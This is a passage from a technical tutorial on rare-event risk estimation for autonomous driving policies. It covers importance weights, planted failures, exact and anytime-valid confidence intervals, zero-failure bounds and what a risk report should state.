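The engineer should also calculate how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. Suppose half of a log comes from the old driving policy and half from the very cautious one, and it contains 50 crashes of weight 0.01 and one, from the cautious policy, of weight 10. That one crash supplies 95% of the estimate. She should check its recorded probabilities and then run the new policy in the same situation. She should not delete it, because without the cautious policy's crashes the estimate averages only half the true risk.

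All these figures depend on the failures that happened to occur. In the late-braking example, a typical log had an effective sample size of 50 and no crash contributed more than 2% of the estimate, but the estimate was only half the true risk.

### Repetitions and known answers

Without relying on a formula, independent repetitions show how much an estimate varies. The repetitions must use new runs or new logs, because resampling the same log, as in the bootstrap, cannot produce a crash that the log doesn't contain.

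Repeated estimates can agree and still be misleading. Ten separate logs of 10,000 old episodes would all give zero for the new manoeuvre about 98% of the time. Repeating the estimate with a different importance function or proposal distribution is more informative. If the estimates disagree by more than their intervals allow, the program has an error or the sample is too small.

Another check is to apply the whole procedure to a milder failure that is common enough to count. Suppose 2% of the new manoeuvres bring the car within half a metre of another vehicle, and nothing else does. The new policy then has such a near miss in 1% of its episodes, so 1,000 fresh episodes contain about ten. The old log would give an estimate of zero 82% of the time and at least 0.05 otherwise, and both clearly disagree with the count.

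Bréhier and colleagues checked their algorithm against 600 million ordinary runs at a setting where the probability was about 0.00036, and the results agreed. The program that mishandled ties by retiring one run at a time was wrong by a factor of only two at that setting, but by nearly 90 at the rarer one. A small discrepancy in the milder case may therefore become much larger in the rarer case. Agreement in the milder case also gives no assurance about failures that occur without the milder event, such as a tyre that bursts without a near miss.

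An engineer can also plant a failure whose probability she knows. In the new-manoeuvre log, she could mark each episode that contains the manoeuvre as a failure at random, with probability 0.0002. A few hundred fresh episodes can show that the new policy uses the manoeuvre about half the time, so the planted failure has a probability of about 0.0001. She then runs the estimator on the marked log, and repeats the marking and estimation many times. If the log contains ten episodes with the manoeuvre, the estimates average 0.0001, which suggests that the estimator handles the weights correctly. But 99.8% of the estimates are zero, which shows that the log is far too small.

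Marking old episodes as failures after training cannot detect the bias that arises when a learner trains on its test data, because the learner never trained on these planted failures. To test for this bias, an evaluator has to plant the failures before training and then repeat the training.

With many planted failures, an evaluator needs a way to score the estimates. The squared error of the logarithm is undefined when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu explain that earlier work avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, but nobody has those answers in deployment. Their score stays finite at zero and has an adjustable exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, it penalises estimates ten times too high and ten times too low about equally, and a larger exponent penalises underestimates more.

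### Failures the data never reached

A log without the new manoeuvre would look the same whether the manoeuvre was harmless or always fatal, as with the earlier log without right turns. Any check calculated from the log would therefore give the same result in both cases.

A few safe examples of a manoeuvre provide little evidence about whether it is dangerous. If the manoeuvre causes a crash with probability 0.0002, ten in a row will be safe with probability 0.9998¹⁰ = 99.8%, compared with 100% if it never causes one. Suppose a test on logs of ten manoeuvres raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when the manoeuvre is harmless. It can then raise the alarm in at most about 5.2% of cases when the manoeuvre is dangerous. This limit comes from the data, so it applies to any test with the same false alarm rate.

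The planted failure and the near-miss count did better because the engineer added information from fresh episodes, which showed that the new policy often used the manoeuvre. A hundred such episodes would be too few to estimate the risk, but even they would have shown about 50 manoeuvres, compared with ten in the whole log.

### Intervals when failures are few

The standard 95% interval for a counted failure rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is wrong when there are few failures. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution. The table compares the two intervals, in crashes per 10,000 episodes.

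| Crashes seen in 10,000 episodes | Normal interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 |

If the true risk is 0.0001, the normal interval from 10,000 episodes contains it only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of samples of that size have no crash.

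Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that it is circular to justify the normal interval by having observed, say, 30 failures, because inferring the expected number of failures from the observed number already relies on a similar approximation. Even if the expected number is 30 and the variance is known, the theorem they cite only guarantees that the coverage of a one-sided limit is within about 9 percentage points of the stated level.

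Wilson's interval, a common improvement on the normal one, isn't guaranteed to achieve its stated coverage either. If 0.17 crashes are expected, there is a 16% chance of seeing at least one, and Wilson's interval then lies entirely above the true value. The exact interval always has at least the stated coverage. It is somewhat wider than necessary, but that is reasonable in a safety report.

Bai and Lam also give exact intervals for testing that continues until a set number of failures. If an engineer decides in advance to stop at the tenth crash, and it comes in episode 100,000, the 95% interval for the crash probability is about 0.000048 to 0.00017. This stopping rule fixes the relative precision in advance, but not the number of episodes needed.

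For adaptive splitting, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) prove in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the estimate is approximately normal for a large number of runs if the program can draw perfect replacement runs at every level. With 400 runs and a risk of 0.0001, the ideal relative error of 15% gives an interval of about 30% either side of the estimate. They don't know how quickly the approximation becomes accurate as the number of runs grows. For the particle with two channels, the interval would be far too narrow.

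### When there are no failures

If a frozen policy completes n fresh episodes without a failure, its risk of failure per episode is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.0003 after 10,000 episodes. This is because a policy with risk p passes all n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (ln 0.05 is about −3). The table's 3.7 is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

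*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) turns the same calculation into a stopping rule. To claim that the risk is below 0.0001, an engineer needs 29,956 episodes in a row without failure. Safe policies often don't pass this test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that when the true risk is half the tolerated risk, the chance of passing is only about 22%.

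The evaluator may check the count as often as she likes, provided the count starts with the first episode. If she restarts it after every crash, the guarantee no longer holds. A policy with a crash risk of exactly 0.0001 per episode would then always pass eventually, after about 190,000 episodes on average.

Applying the 3/n limit to reweighted data can badly understate the risk. Suppose the new manoeuvre crashed with probability 0.02, which makes the risk 0.01. The old log would still contain no crash 82% of the time, and the engineer would report a limit of 0.0003. If no failure can have a weight above w_max, each old episode fails with probability at least p/w_max, so the correct limit is 3w_max/n, which here is 3 × 500/10,000 = 0.15. This formula holds even if the logging policy adapts. For tests drawn from a defensive mixture with 10% ordinary episodes, no weight exceeds 10, so the limit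 is 30/n.

An engineer who has seen a system fail in a few ways may also want upper limits on the probabilities of the kinds of failure she has not seen. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a limit of ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of possible kinds, α is the allowed chance of error and n is the number of episodes. With 50 kinds and 10,000 episodes, every unseen kind has a probability below about 0.0007, with 95% confidence. The formula must use all 50 kinds, even if only 30 remain unseen, because the data determined which ones those are. Colombi and colleagues also prove that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no useful limit can depend on n and α alone. Their alternative uses the observed frequencies of the kinds already seen.

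### Confidence sequences

Engineers usually check the results more than once. If they compute a new 95% interval after every batch and stop when one looks good, the true confidence is below 95%, because each check is another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each episode, built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. It therefore stays valid no matter when the engineers stop.

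Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct such sequences for data from changing logging policies. The method resembles betting. For each candidate risk c, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true risk is higher. After each episode, the program multiplies the money by

1 + λ(wᵢYᵢ − c),

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/c and depends only on earlier episodes. If c is the true risk, each factor averages one given the past, whichever policy was driving. The money can't become negative, so by a result called Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can rule out any c for which it does, which gives her a lower limit. For an upper limit, she applies the same method to wᵢ(1 − Yᵢ), whose mean is the probability of a safe episode.

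The theorem covers problems with one decision per round, but the argument only requires each term to have the right mean given the past, and whole-trajectory weights meet that requirement too. The maximum weight doesn't have to be known, but the target policy must be fixed in advance, the recorded probabilities must be correct, and the target policy's risk must stay constant. In one simulation, the true value changed abruptly after 1,000 rounds and the confidence sequence missed the new average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer another confidence sequence for the average value so far.

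Pooled weights don't fit this argument when the logging policies adapt. For those, Biswas and Zhu offer only the large-sample result described earlier.

This upper limit is useful when the log covers only part of what the target does, because the average of w(1 − Y) then falls short of the probability of a safe episode, which can only raise the limit. If the old policy never used the new manoeuvre, the upper limit would usually stay above about 0.5, even though the estimate is zero.

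For fresh episodes, repeated looks raise the upper limit only modestly. If the gambler bets the largest possible stakes and there are no failures, the limit is again 3/n, but a single failure would lose all the money. With half those stakes, the limit is about 6/n after no failures and 7.4/n after one, compared with an exact one-sided limit of 4.7/n for a single look after one failure.

For reweighted data, the limits can be very wide. In the overtaking example, 10,000 old episodes give a relative error of 10%, but the upper limit is typically about 0.012, or 120 times the risk, because the weights of the safe episodes vary between 0.01 and 1.25, which is far more than the risk of 0.0001. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce this noise by including a prediction of each outcome. If the prediction is always "safe", the term becomes essentially 1 − wY, which varies only when there is a crash.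 An engineer who knows that none of the target's failures can have a weight above 0.01 could then choose her stakes to get an upper limit of about 0.00013. She has to know this from the policies themselves, since she can't use the log to rule out a failure with a larger weight that hasn't happened yet.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) found such sequences fairly tight in experiments but left the theory of their width open. Choosing the stakes is harder when events are rare. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), which compares predictions of extreme values, therefore tunes the stakes on an initial part of the data and applies the guarantee only to the rest. If that initial part contains no crashes, an engineer has little to tune on. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences to find the best policy in a finite list while data are still arriving.

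### What a risk report should state

A reader can't judge a failure probability without knowing which policy it describes and how many failures it is based on. The table lists what a report should contain, filled in for a new-manoeuvre log with ten manoeuvres and no crash. A report that uses splitting should also give the importance functions, the number of repetitions and how many of them gave an estimate of zero.

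| Item | Entry for the new-manoeuvre log |
|---|---|
| Policy | The new checkpoint, drawing its actions at random |
| Failure and conditions | Any crash during one episode, on the usual mix of roads and weather |
| Link between policy and data | None: the engineer fixed the policy without using the log and tested no other checkpoint |
| Data | 10,000 episodes of the old policy, a number set in advance, with none deleted |
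| Method and guarantee | Plain trajectory weights, unbiased if the recorded probabilities are correct |
| Estimate | 0 |
| Failures behind the estimate | None, so the effective sample size is 0 and there is no largest weight to examine |
| Average weight | 1.0 |
| Weakest coverage | The new manoeuvre, in half of the target's episodes but only 10 of the 10,000 in the log |
| Upper limit | 0.15 with 95% confidence, from a single look and a maximum weight of 500 |
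| Milder failure | No near misses in the log, but about 10 in 1,000 fresh episodes |
| Planted failure | Correct on average, but zero in 99.8% of trials |
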